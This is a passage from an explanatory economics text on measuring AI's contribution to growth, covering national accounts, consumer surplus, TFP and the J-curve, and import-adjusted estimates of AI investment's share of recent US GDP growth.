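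Trammell considers slow growth after full automation possible, but he doesn't expect it. If robots can make everything, including more robots, output could grow as fast as the robots multiply. Some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, and Trammell expects that machines could eventually do better. He gives a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural resources or human contact, will permanently hold growth back before it has risen more than tenfold. His median forecast is that growth peaks at about ten times today's rate.

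Trammell accepts that countries with higher GDP are nearly always better places to live, and that people are usually better off in decades when GDP is higher. But these comparisons of real countries and decades don't show that, of two possible futures for AI, the one with faster growth would be better.

### Free, bundled and fast-improving AI

The US national accounts have no separate line for AI, according to BEA's *Early Estimates of AI's Economic Impact*. Payments for AI are spread across categories such as software and cloud computing, and many users pay nothing. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, report that OpenAI had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service in May 2025, and an estimated 400 million weekly users. On those figures, about 96% of users were not paying for it. GDP includes any extra output that a company produces with the free version and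 sells, but not the time a family saves by using it to plan a vacation.

Companies also add AI to products that people already buy. If an office program adds an AI assistant but still costs $10 a month, customers get more for their money. Statisticians should treat this as a price cut, which would raise real output. Brookings' *Counting AI* argues that price indexes for software are often too coarse or slow to capture such improvements.

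Statisticians adjust some prices for quality. With the hedonic method, they use regression to estimate how a product's price depends on its features, then remove the part of a price change that comes from better features. Coyle and Poquiz point out that agencies use such methods more often for goods with stable, visible features, such as cars. The quality of an AI service is harder to describe and can improve a great deal without any change in price.

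Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, show how much the choice of price index matters. They tracked the cheapest model available at each level of benchmark performance and found that the price per token fell by about 97% a year, so a dollar bought 35 times as many tokens as a year earlier. But the number of tokens models used to answer benchmark questions grew by a factor of about 2.2 each year. After allowing for this, a dollar bought about 16 times as much AI output, a 94% fall in price.

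American spending on computing for AI grew an estimated 2.4-fold a year in 2024 and 2025. If half of all computing went to running models for users, and quality-adjusted output per dollar grew 16-fold a year, then the output from this half grew about 39-fold a year (2.4 × 16). With a price index that fell by only 20% a year, the same spending would imply about threefold growth.

If all of this improvement had passed into final goods and services, American growth would have been up to two percentage points higher in 2024 and four points higher in 2025. Korinek and McKelvey call this an upper bound, and it is almost certainly far too high. Benchmark scores are an uncertain guide to economic value, and a company that gets 16 times as much AI for its money doesn't produce 16 times as much. Korinek and McKelvey don't claim that official growth figures are already badly wrong. Earlier studies of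 the internet and digital services similarly found measurement errors that were real but too small to explain the slowdown in productivity.

Their estimates also show how old prices can distort comparisons of size. In current dollars, AI computation added an estimated $251 billion of value in the United States in 2025, less than 1% of GDP. In chained 2023 dollars, the figure is $31 trillion, about as much as the whole American economy. BEA warns that chained-dollar levels exaggerate the importance of products whose output grows quickly while their prices collapse, and advises comparing sizes by current spending. By that measure AI is still a small part of the economy, but spending on it is growing much faster than GDP.

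Output is also hard to measure in services that use AI, because statisticians often infer it from revenue or costs. Suppose AI halves the time a lawyer needs to draft a contract, and the lawyer halves the fee. If the price index tracks the price of a contract, the index falls by half and real output stays the same. If it tracks the lawyer's hourly rate, the index stays the same and output appears to fall by half, although clients get the same contracts. Coyle and Poquiz warn that AI could reduce measured output in this way when chatbots assess patients or speed up legal work, even if people are better off.

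### An estimate of what consumers gain

GDP leaves out consumer surplus, the difference between what something is worth to buyers and what they pay for it. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) estimated that generative AI gave Americans a consumer surplus of about $172 billion a year in early 2026, up from $116 billion in mid-2025.

They surveyed 1,491 users in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026. Each person saw one offer, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500, and said whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange. Brynjolfsson and colleagues then fitted a curve to the answers:

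share of users who keep AI = 1 / (1 + (p / m)^b)

where p is the offer, m is the offer that half of users would accept, and b measures how quickly people give in as the offer rises. The area under the curve up to $500 is the average value, which came to $124.50 a month. Multiplying by 115 million users and 12 months gives $172 billion.

Half of users would accept an offer of only about $11 a month. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, the large gap between this median and the average suggests that a small number of users get far more value than the rest. The gap also makes the total very sensitive to the $500 cap. The published average and median imply that b is about 0.4, and for any b of 1 or less, the area under the curve has no upper limit without a cap. Raising the cap to $1,000 would increase the total by about 60%, to roughly $280 billion, and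 lowering it to $250 would reduce the total to about $105 billion. In the survey, 12% of people refused even $500.

Nobody in the survey had to give up AI or received the money, so the answers may not match what people would do. The samples also came from online surveys. Nearly half of the users in 2026 used AI for work, and GDP may already include some of the value they had in mind. The comparison over time is also unclear because the paper gives two figures for the 2025 median, $3.39 and $2.27.

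Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compare the surplus with $14.2 billion in worldwide consumer revenue. That figure is a forecast the research firm Gartner published in mid-2025, but the surplus is so much larger that consumers probably receive far more value than they pay for.

Adding this surplus to GDP would not turn slow growth into explosive growth. The surplus rose by $56 billion in about eight months, a little under 0.2% of American GDP. Collis used the same general approach and reported that counting Facebook's benefits would have added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to American growth between 2004 and 2017.

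### Choosing a measure for a claim about AI

Anyone who wants to test a claim about AI and growth should choose the measure before looking at the figures. Otherwise it is easy to pick whichever measure supports the claim.

Gross world product suits claims about the whole world, including the definitions of transformative AI and slow takeoff that Cotra and Christiano use. It also doesn't count business moving between countries as growth. But it includes growth in poorer countries that are catching up by adopting existing technology, and it can hide an early acceleration in one place. The United States produces about 15% of world output, adjusted for price differences between countries. If its growth jumped to 10% while the rest of the world grew by 3%, gross world product would grow by only about 4%.

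A leading country's GDP would show such a jump sooner, and the figures come out every quarter. But AI companies may build their data centers in one country and sell to customers in another, so it can be hard to say which country AI's output belongs to. A country could also grow quickly by selling AI abroad before AI had made most of its own industries more productive.

Total output is a better measure than output per person of the resources that governments and companies can put into armies, research or computing. It also fits the long history of doublings, which output per person does not, since most early growth came from rising population. Output per person is the better measure of living standards. If output grows by 2.5% and the population by 0.5%, output per person grows by about 2%. But this is an average, so it can rise while most people gain nothing, which could happen if the owners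 of AI receive nearly all the benefits.

GDP relies mostly on prices and payments that statisticians can observe, and governments calculate it by shared rules. A welfare measure can include free services, leisure and health, but someone has to decide what they are worth. It should also include harms. Brookings lists cyberattacks, loss of privacy and damage to the value of creative work among the harms from AI that GDP leaves out.

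Measures such as the Human Development Index, which combines income with health and education, cover some of what GDP omits. But Trammell points out that they share GDP's problem with new goods because they include real income or consumption. He would choose a different measure for each question, such as energy use to measure how fast civilization is consuming its available resources. For people's well-being, he prefers a measure that he and Charles Jones built from interest rates and the value people place on staying alive. He thinks real GDP growth may be a reasonable guide to how fast the world seems to be changing, as long as people's spending reflects what they pay attention to.

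## Splitting productivity growth into its sources

Labor productivity, or output per hour, can rise because workers have more equipment, because they are more skilled, or because firms make better use of both. Growth accounting divides the rise among these sources. Anyone who credits AI with the rise should be able to say which source AI affected, because productivity can also rise without new technology, as it can when an economy recovers from a slump.

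### The growth-accounting formula

Suppose the owners of capital receive a fraction α of all income and workers receive the rest. Economists usually assume that firms pay for each input in proportion to what it adds to production. Then 1% more capital raises output by α percent, and 1% more labor raises it by 1 − α percent:

output growth = TFP growth + α × capital growth + (1 − α) × (growth in hours + growth in skills)

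Subtracting growth in hours from both sides gives the formula for labor productivity:

labor productivity growth = TFP growth + α × capital deepening + (1 − α) × growth in skills

To measure skills, BLS sorts workers by age, education and sex and gives more weight to the hours of groups that earn more.

Suppose α is 0.4, capital per hour grows by 2%, skills grow by 0.5%, and output per hour grows by 2%. Capital deepening then contributes 0.8 percentage points and skills contribute 0.3. The remaining 0.9 points are TFP growth, which nobody measures directly.

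BLS's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) gives the official breakdown for American private nonfarm business. The last three columns are contributions in percentage points, which don't always add up because of rounding.

| Period | Labor productivity growth per year | Capital deepening | Skills | TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 2.2% | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 2000–2007 | 2.7% | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
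| 2007–2019 | 1.5% | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 2019–2025 | 2.2% | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 2024 | 3.0% | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 2025 | 2.2% | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Productivity grew 0.7 percentage points a year faster in 2019–2025 than in 2007–2019. TFP contributed about 0.4 points of the increase and capital deepening about 0.2.

### Where AI could appear

AI adds to capital deepening when companies buy chips, build data centers or develop software. A law firm that rents an AI system owns no new capital, but the provider's computers count in the national total. The effect was hard to see through 2024. Computers and other information-processing equipment contributed 0.3 percentage points to capital growth that year, down from 0.5 in 2019.

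AI adds to TFP when firms get more from the same people and equipment, for example by scheduling deliveries better. It also adds to TFP if it lets a beginner do an expert's work, because BLS would still classify the beginner by age and education.

The skills term can rise even when nobody has learned anything. In 2020, when younger and less educated workers were the most likely to lose their jobs, BLS's measure of skills rose 2.8%. It fell 0.8% the next year as they returned to work. If companies use AI instead of hiring recent graduates, the accounts will show a more skilled workforce.

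AI that only saves labor raises both capital deepening and TFP. If hours fall by 1% while output and capital stay the same, output per hour rises by about 1%. With α at 0.4, capital deepening accounts for 0.4 points of this rise, even though capital has not grown, and TFP accounts for 0.6 points.

### What else ends up in TFP

TFP is what remains after subtracting the other terms, so it also includes measurement errors and the effects of market power. Fernald (2014), in *A Quarterly, Utilization-Adjusted Series on Total Factor Productivity*, notes that if firms can charge more than their costs, income shares no longer measure how much each input adds to output.

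Errors in counting workers have the same effect. According to The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026*, many American businesses include unauthorized immigrants in the headcounts they report to BLS, but leave them out of their reports to state unemployment insurance programs, which require names and Social Security numbers. BLS uses the state reports to correct its job counts. If this understated growth in hours by one percentage point in a year, it would overstate labor productivity growth by one point and TFP growth by 0.6 points, when total TFP growth in 2025 was only 0.8%.

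The capital figures for the latest year are also rough. BLS tracks 90 asset types in earlier years but only six broad groups in the most recent one. So any claim about AI is weak if it depends on a few tenths of a percentage point of TFP growth in a single year.

### Adjusting for how hard people and machines work

A hypothetical factory can make 1,000 units a week. In a slump it receives orders for only 800, but it keeps all its staff because trained workers are hard to replace. When orders recover, output rises by 25% with the same people, paid hours and machines. Labor productivity and TFP both rise by 25%, even though the factory is using no new technology.

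The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, part of the US central bank, publishes a version of TFP that tries to remove such swings. Fernald, who designed it, defines

utilization growth = α × growth in machine time + (1 − α) × growth in effort

adjusted TFP growth = TFP growth − utilization growth

Machine time is how much of the week equipment is running, and effort is how hard people work in each hour. National statistics include neither, so Fernald estimates both from hours per worker. A firm that needs more from its staff will probably have them work both longer and harder, and it will run its machines longer too, so a change in hours suggests that machine time and effort have also changed. Fernald takes estimates of how closely the three move together in each industry from earlier research and applies them to quarterly data. He first filters out slow trends in hours, so the adjustment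 reflects only swings lasting up to about eight years.

The method fails if hours per worker change for some other reason, and AI might be one. *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn't more efficient* (Bove, 2026) describes a study of 200 employees at an American technology company. AI saved them time on tasks, but they often filled it with other work, took fewer breaks and spent more time on the job. If many people did this, the adjustment would attribute their longer hours to ordinary high demand and subtract too much from TFP.

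Philip Luck, an economist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites the adjusted figure in *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. Adjusted TFP grew by 0.07% over the four quarters to early 2026, while labor productivity grew by about 2.5%.

A later reading is lower still. According to the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), which the bank updated in August, adjusted TFP fell by 0.42% over the four quarters to the second quarter of 2026. Unadjusted TFP grew by 1.1%. Averaging the bank's quarterly rates gives this breakdown:

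| Source | Contribution (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Harder use of workers and equipment | 1.5 |
| Capital deepening and skills | 0.9 |
| Adjusted TFP | −0.4 |
| **Labor productivity growth** | **2.0** |

Annualized adjusted TFP growth was 2.4% in the third quarter of 2025 and −2.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Because the measure swings so much, a decline in a single year is weak evidence that American technology got worse.

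A longer period is more informative. Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, calculated that output per hour in American business grew by 2.5% a year from early 2023 to mid-2026, up from 1.5% a year between 2005 and 2022. Adjusted TFP growth rose only from 0.5% to 0.7%, which accounts for about a fifth of the acceleration. Capital investment and utilization contributed 1.3 percentage points a year, nearly double what they had before. During the computer and internet boom of 1996–2004, adjusted TFP grew by 2% a year.

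AI can contribute to labor productivity growth even when TFP grows slowly, because investment in AI adds to capital deepening. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) suggests that AI may so far have given workers better tools without making the economy more efficient in other ways. It points out that labor productivity also pulled ahead of TFP in mid-1996, early in the computer boom. That is only one precedent, however, and heavy investment can turn out to be a mistake.

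### Luck's reading of the slowdown in hours

Luck argues that the recent rise in productivity has little to do with technology. American labor productivity grew by about 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019 and by 2.4% a year from 2022 onward. Output growth barely changed between the two periods, but annual growth in labor input fell by about 1.3 percentage points.

Luck thinks productivity grew because firms were shedding workers they had not needed. In 2020 and 2021 many firms kept people on the payroll because they expected demand to recover, but it recovered slowly. When they later cut the surplus workers, output per hour rose. If that is the cause, productivity growth should slow once the surplus is gone.

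Luck offers two more pieces of evidence from the national totals. First, growth in capital input also slowed, which is odd if companies were investing heavily in technology to replace labor, unless statisticians were missing much of the investment. Second, Luck thinks the recent figures look like 2009. After the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, productivity rose mainly because firms cut hours faster than output. From 1995 to 2000, by contrast, productivity rose while output grew by about 5% a year, well above its usual 3%.

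The size of the federal deficit depends partly on who is right. Luck reports that the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares official budget forecasts for Congress, added an allowance for AI to its productivity forecast in February 2026. The office estimates that each change of 0.1 percentage points in productivity growth changes the deficit by about $300 billion over ten years. Luck calculates that if the part of the acceleration that came from labor fully reversed, the government would borrow about $2.2 trillion more.

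But labor-saving technology would also produce the pattern Luck describes. Imagine two firms with 100 employees each. One has ten people with nothing to do and lets them go. The other has 100 busy people, rents an AI system that does the work of ten, and lets ten go. At both firms, output stays the same, hours fall by 10%, and output per hour rises by 11%. Their accounts differ only in the rent for the AI.

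Luck's claim that slower labor growth can explain the entire rise in TFP doesn't identify the cause either. If output growth holds steady while labor growth slows, TFP has to rise, whatever the reason. With α at 0.4, a 1.3-point slowdown in labor growth should have cut output growth by about 0.8 points. Idle workers leaving, better technology, harder work or a counting error could have made up the difference.

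The utilization adjustment should in principle distinguish the two firms, because average effort per hour rises only at the one that had idle staff. The San Francisco Fed's weak adjusted figures therefore give Luck some support. However, the adjustment relies on hours per worker, which may not change at either firm if the remaining staff still work 40-hour weeks.

The choice of starting date matters as well. BLS compares whole business cycles, and its figures show almost the opposite of Luck's pattern.

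| Growth per year, private nonfarm business | 2007–2019 | 2019–2025 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 2.1% | 2.7% | +0.6 |
| Hours | 0.6% | 0.5% | −0.1 |
| Labor productivity | 1.5% | 2.2% | +0.7 |
| Capital input | 2.4% | 2.6% | +0.2 |

Here nearly all of the increase in productivity growth came from faster output growth, and capital growth rose slightly. BLS's earlier period includes the deep recession that began at the end of 2007, which held down both output and hours. Luck's earlier period starts in 2013, when the recovery was well under way. Neither choice is wrong, but the finding is fragile because it reverses when the baseline moves by six years.

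The longer comparison also raises a difficulty for Luck's explanation. If firms kept surplus workers in 2020 and let them go by 2025, productivity would fall and then recover, with no net effect between 2019 and 2025. Yet productivity grew by 2.2% a year over that period, faster than in either Luck's baseline or BLS's. Shedding surplus workers can explain why growth was fast after 2022, but it can't explain why productivity ended up above its old path, unless firms already had surplus workers in 2019 or had too few workers in 2025.

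Fewer people may also have been available to hire. Li notes that unemployment has stayed near 4.1% since late 2024 even though job growth slowed sharply, which suggests that the supply of workers and the demand for them fell together. This weakens the comparison with the 1990s. BLS's figures show productivity growing by 2.2% a year in both 1990–2000 and 2019–2025, but output grew much faster in the 1990s because hours grew by 1.7% a year instead of 0.5%. With so few new workers, an economy could have a technology boom as large as the one in the 1990s and still have slower output growth.

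National totals can't settle the dispute, which is why Luck also compares industries that use AI a lot with those that use it little.

### General-purpose technologies and slow adoption

Economists who expect more from AI often say that it is too early to look for its effects. They regard AI as a general-purpose technology, one that is used across the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, gives the internal combustion engine, electricity and the computer as earlier examples. By his account, such technologies have raised annual productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points for a decade or two, but often only after a long delay.

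Electricity is the standard example of a long delay between a discovery and its productivity gains. In *The AI Moment?*, Daly (2026) traces nearly a century between the discovery of how to generate current, around the 1830s, and the strong productivity growth of 1920–1940. Thomas Edison brought electric lighting to market in 1879, and Nikola Tesla developed a motor for alternating current in the 1880s. Early factories often replaced their steam engine with one large electric motor and changed nothing else, so belts and shafts still carried power to the machines. The large gains came after manufacturers gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange the floor to suit the work. They then had to redesign production and retrain their workers.

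Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, thinks much of today's use of AI resembles the single large motor. For example, banks use AI to review the documents in a loan application, but the application goes through the same steps as before.

The history of electricity is a poor guide to when to expect productivity gains from AI. Electricity's gains came almost a century after the first discoveries but only about 40 years after Edison's lighting. AI research began in the 1940s and 1950s, while ChatGPT appeared in 2022, so the precedent could mean that AI's gains are overdue or decades away.

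The gains may not arrive smoothly, either. A reader of Syverson's article objected that an old factory gained almost nothing from electricity until its owners rebuilt it, and then gained a great deal at once. Even if that is right, owners rebuilt at different times, so national productivity could still have risen gradually. If many firms can reorganize around AI at the same time because the change is mostly in software, national productivity could rise more abruptly.

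### The productivity J-curve

Slow adoption delays the benefits of a general-purpose technology. Syverson, Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock have argued that such a technology also distorts measured productivity, which first falls below true productivity and later grows faster than it. They call this pattern the productivity J-curve.

Productivity can be mismeasured because accounts leave out some investment. A company that pays its employees to redesign its work around AI is investing in the future, just as if it had paid them to put up an office building. But the accounts would count the building as output, while they record only the cost of the redesign. Output and productivity therefore look too low during the redesign. Once the new organization is in place, it helps to produce goods every year but isn't counted as capital, so the company appears to get more output from the same inputs,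 and productivity growth looks too high.

Suppose a firm with 100 employees sells $10 million of goods a year. In the first year after it adopts AI, ten employees reorganize the firm instead of making goods, and sales fall to $9 million. In the second year all 100 make goods again, and the new methods raise sales to $11 million. Suppose also that the reorganization was worth the $1 million in sales it cost.

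| | Before AI | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods sold | $10 million | $9 million | $11 million |
| Unrecorded investment | 0 | $1 million | 0 |
| True output | $10 million | $10 million | $11 million |
| Measured growth in output per worker | | −10% | +22% |
| True growth in output per worker | | 0% | +10% |

Someone looking only at the second year would credit AI with more than twice the real gain. Over both years together, measured and true output per worker rise by the same 10%.

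TFP is still overstated even then. If an investor would have wanted $300,000 a year in return for funding the reorganization, about three points of the 10% are the return on that capital. True TFP rose by about 7%, but the official method would give 10% because it doesn't count that capital.

Unrecorded investment distorts measured productivity growth only while that investment is changing. If ten employees worked on reorganization every year, measured productivity would drop once and then grow normally. Unrecorded investment would have to rise by about $310 billion in a year to hide one percentage point of growth in the $31 trillion American economy, and by a similar amount the next year to hide another point.

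These errors can add up over time. Syverson reports that for earlier technologies the understatement could last well over a decade, with a total error of more than 10%. According to *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson found that counting unrecorded investment would put the 2017 level of TFP 15.9% above the official figure. If that gap built up evenly over 20 years, it would be about 0.7 percentage points a year, as much as all the adjusted TFP growth that Li found since 2023.

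Some evidence points to a dip among firms that adopt AI. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites firm-level Census Bureau data in which industrial AI disrupted production at first and most firms later improved. But a firm can also produce less because a new system works badly, and sales figures alone don't show whether the firm was building something useful in the meantime.

The J-curve is easy to apply after the fact, because its proponents can attribute slow productivity growth to firms investing and fast growth to that investment paying off. Syverson accepts that even a long period of slow growth with widespread use of AI would not show that AI was having no effect. The theory is useful as evidence only when someone separately estimates how much firms are spending on training and reorganization and checks the size of the dip against that estimate.

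### Brynjolfsson's claim that the upturn has begun

In February 2026 Brynjolfsson, who directs Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, argued in the *Financial Times* that the American economy was moving from the investment phase of the J-curve into a "harvest phase" (summarized in Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). The economy had kept growing in 2025, but BLS had just cut its estimate of the jobs added that year from 584,000 to 181,000. In 2024 the economy had added 1.46 million. Brynjolfsson calculated that productivity had risen by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its 1.4% average over the previous decade.

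The revision to the job count explains little of this by itself. It removed about 400,000 jobs from a total of roughly 160 million, which raises output per worker by about a quarter of a percent. The revision also relied on the state records that leave out unauthorized immigrants, so some of the jobs it removed may have existed.

Later figures for productivity growth in 2025 were lower than Brynjolfsson's. FloorDaily's *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026) reported BLS's March estimates of 2.5% growth from the fourth quarter of 2024 to the fourth quarter of 2025 and 2.1% growth from the 2024 average to the 2025 average. When Brynjolfsson wrote, forecasters expected annualized GDP growth of 3.7% for the last quarter of 2025, but the official figure that Brown later charted was 0.2%.

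2025 doesn't look like a turning point in BLS's breakdown either. Labor productivity grew more slowly than in 2024, and TFP growth fell by almost half, from 1.5% to 0.8%. In the harvest phase of a J-curve, measured TFP growth should rise, because firms are using capital that the statistics don't count.

Syverson doubts that AI started the acceleration, which began in mid-2022, before ChatGPT was released and when investment in AI was still small relative to the economy. Americans were also changing jobs and starting businesses at unusually high rates around that time, which may have moved workers into more productive firms. Syverson thinks AI may be contributing by now, and that this becomes more plausible the longer fast growth lasts. Productivity growth of 2.2% a year instead of 1.5% would make GDP per person 7% higher after a decade, a large gain but smaller than those from earlier general-purpose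 technologies.

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote that AI was "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data", and that a J-curve might or might not explain its absence. But according to Bove, about 750 company executives surveyed by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta reported larger productivity gains from AI than researchers could find in measures such as revenue. The researchers attributed the gap to delays before the gains reach output, but executives may also overrate tools they have chosen to buy.

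Brynjolfsson cautioned that confirming a trend would take several more periods of strong growth. According to the San Francisco Fed, business productivity grew at annual rates of 0.1% and 1.2% in the first two quarters of 2026. BLS reported 4.9% for nonfarm business in the third quarter. The three quarters average about 2%, which is above the old pace of 1.4% but below the 2.7% that Brynjolfsson took as the start of the harvest phase.

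## Separating spending on AI from the gains of using it

Building and equipping a data center adds the same amount to GDP whether or not anyone later uses it. AI can therefore raise growth before it makes anyone more productive. If the computers prove useful, they later raise output per hour, partly through capital deepening. Most estimates of AI's contribution to recent American growth count only the spending on construction and equipment.

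### How the accounts assign growth to a component

Statisticians divide GDP growth among consumer spending, investment, government spending and net exports, and then among the parts of each. The contribution of any component is roughly

contribution to growth = component's share of GDP × component's growth rate

Housing investment is a simple example. *Residential Investment Nowcasted Down* (Chinn, 2026) cites a running estimate from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta that housing investment was falling at an annual rate of 7.9% in the fourth quarter of 2026. The decline took 0.29 percentage points off GDP growth, which implies that housing investment was about 3.7% of GDP.

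Consumer spending is about two-thirds of GDP, so when it grows by 1%, it adds about 0.67 percentage points to GDP growth. A component that makes up 1% of GDP has to grow by 67% to add as much. Investment in computers and related equipment has sometimes grown even faster, for example at an annual rate of 104% in the first quarter of 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026).

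Spending adds to growth only while it is rising. If companies spend $800 billion on data centers this year and $800 billion next year, that spending adds nothing to next year's growth. If they cut back to $600 billion next year, it reduces growth.

### Why imports have to come out

Suppose an American company buys a $100 server that another American company assembled from $70 of imported parts. Investment rises by $100 and imports by $70. GDP counts investment and subtracts imports, so it rises by $30, the value of the work done in the United States. The subtraction only removes the $70 of investment that was produced abroad, so it doesn't mean that imports make a country poorer. If the whole server came from abroad, buying it would add nothing to GDP.

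Much of the equipment in American data centers comes from abroad. American companies such as Nvidia design the chips, but factories in Asia make most of them. Carpinelli and colleagues found that imported servers came largely from Mexico and Vietnam.

Three economists at the Federal Reserve Board, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, estimated AI's contribution after subtracting imports. They added up investment in software, data centers, power facilities, and computers and related equipment, then allowed for net imports of computers and parts. Axios (2026) reported their figures for two quarters:

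| Percentage points of annualized growth | Last quarter of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in the four categories | 0.75 | 1.18 |
| Net imports of computers and parts | −0.61 | −0.45 |
| **Net contribution** | **0.14** | **0.73** |

GDP grew at an annual rate of 2.1% in the first quarter of 2026, so the net contribution of 0.73 points was about 35% of growth. That figure already allows for imports, so subtracting the 0.45 points again would count them twice.

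The adjustment for imports is rough. Some imported computers are laptops for households, so Soto and colleagues counted only a fraction of computer imports, equal to capital goods' share of all imported capital and consumer goods. Companies probably buy a much larger share of imported computers than that, because so many are now servers, so the method probably subtracts too little. It also leaves out other AI-related imports. Research cited by Axios found that computer hardware made up only about half of AI-related imports in 2025, and much of the rest was electrical, networking and cooling equipment.

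The opposite error is also possible. The price of a server imported from Mexico may include payment for a chip designed in California. The design work is American output and should enter GDP as an export of services, but Carpinelli and colleagues warn that statisticians may not record all of it.

### Why estimates of AI's share differ so much

Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up 4% of American GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of its growth (Fortune, 2025). The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* described this as roughly 90% of growth coming from data centers and related investment. But Furman's categories also include purchases that companies would have made anyway, such as accounting software and office laptops.

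Carpinelli and colleagues subtracted imports, which Furman did not do. This lowered the estimated contribution of technology investment to growth in the first quarter of 2025 from more than one percentage point to almost 0.3. The contribution was 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third. They estimate that it averaged around 20% of growth over the nine months. Their figures imply about 28% for the first half, the period Furman studied.

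Another method adds up what technology industries produce instead of what companies invest. This automatically excludes imports and includes services that the industries sell, but it also counts much ordinary computer work.

| Estimate | Period | What it covers | Imports | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furman | First half of 2025 | Information-processing equipment and software | Included | 92% |
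| Carpinelli and colleagues, by spending | First half of 2025 | Much the same | Subtracted | About 28% |
| Carpinelli and colleagues, by industry | First half of 2025 | Output of computer makers, data processing and computer services | Excluded | About 40% |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | Software, data centers, power facilities and computers | Computers partly subtracted | About 35% |

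None of these estimates subtracts the growth in software and computer spending that would have happened without AI. If companies would have increased this spending by 7% a year anyway, and it is 4% of GDP, then almost 0.3 percentage points of the gross contribution are not due to AI.

To separate AI spending from other technology spending, researchers usually extend the trend from before the boom and count only spending above it. At S&P Global, Panday and Gruenwald estimated that GDP in the second quarter of 2025 was about 0.5% larger than if technology spending had followed its 2011–2022 trend. Their estimate includes research and development, as does *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026). The research group Epoch AI leaves out software and counts above-trend spending on computers, plus data center construction and networking equipment. Soto and colleagues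 warn that such trends become less reliable over time, because companies' spending would have changed for other reasons too.

A contribution expressed as a percentage of growth is also unstable, because total growth is often small and agencies revise it. The Fed's figure of 0.14 percentage points for the last quarter of 2025 was 10% of growth under the first official estimate of 1.4%, but 70% under the later figure of 0.2%. The contribution in percentage points is a better figure to quote.

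Company announcements are a poor substitute for any of these estimates, because technology companies report their capital spending worldwide and much of it isn't for AI. Soto and colleagues note that servers and networking equipment were only about a third of the property and equipment Amazon owned at the end of 2025, since the company also invests heavily in warehouses and deliveries.

Estimates that treat imports differently can't be compared directly. Renaissance Macro Research, a forecasting firm, estimated in August 2025 that data centers had added more to growth that year than consumer spending had. Carpinelli and colleagues replied that consumer spending contributed 0.4, 1.7 and 2.4 percentage points in the first three quarters, more than technology investment did in each quarter. But they subtracted imports only from technology investment, although Americans also buy many imported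 consumer goods. A fair comparison would subtract imports from both categories.

### The third quarter of 2026

American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second. Brown linked this growth partly to the AI buildout. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that, in the first official estimate, investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% and investment in software at 9.6%. *A 3.4% GDP print hides a ‘haunted’ housing market* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the 37.4% as a rise in "AI equipment spending", but the category includes ordinary computers.

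Increases in consumer and government spending contributed to growth alongside AI. BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) shows that the increase in investment came mainly from equipment and from companies adding to their inventories. Imports rose faster than in the second quarter. Consumer spending and private fixed investment together grew at an annual rate of 5.8%, but that figure includes imported servers at full price, so it overstates how much AI investment added to American output.

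BEA first estimated growth at 3.4% and raised it to 4.3% four weeks later. According to IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026), software accounted for much of the upward revision to investment, mainly because BEA had received revised data on software prices. With lower prices, the same spending counts as more real investment. Across the whole economy, BEA raised its estimate of growth in current dollars by 0.6 points and of real growth by 0.9, so about a third of the revision came from lower estimates of inflation. Crediting AI with the whole software figure would therefore include the effect of revised price data.

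### Why a contribution is not an effect

To find AI's effect on growth, economists have to compare actual GDP with what it would have been without AI. AI's contribution to GDP counts spending on AI without subtracting what the same workers and materials would otherwise have produced. Suppose a construction crew does $10 million of work on a data center, and would otherwise have built $8 million of houses. The data center contributes $10 million to GDP, but the decision to build it raises GDP by only $2 million.

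Furman, who calculated the 92% figure, told Fortune that without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other industries would have grown more. He guessed very roughly that this extra growth might have replaced about half of what the boom added.

Housing is an obvious candidate for such crowding out. *Massive AI spending has a 'crowding out' effect* (Ma, August 2025) reported concerns that the rush to build data centers would make it harder to build homes. In the first estimate for the third quarter of 2026, housing investment fell at an annual rate of 3.3%. Rainey attributed the fall to data centers, but high interest rates and weak demand could also have caused it. Housing investment makes up 3.7% of GDP, so even if data centers caused the entire fall, it took only about 0.12 percentage points off annualized GDP growth. The loss would be larger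 if housing investment would otherwise have grown.

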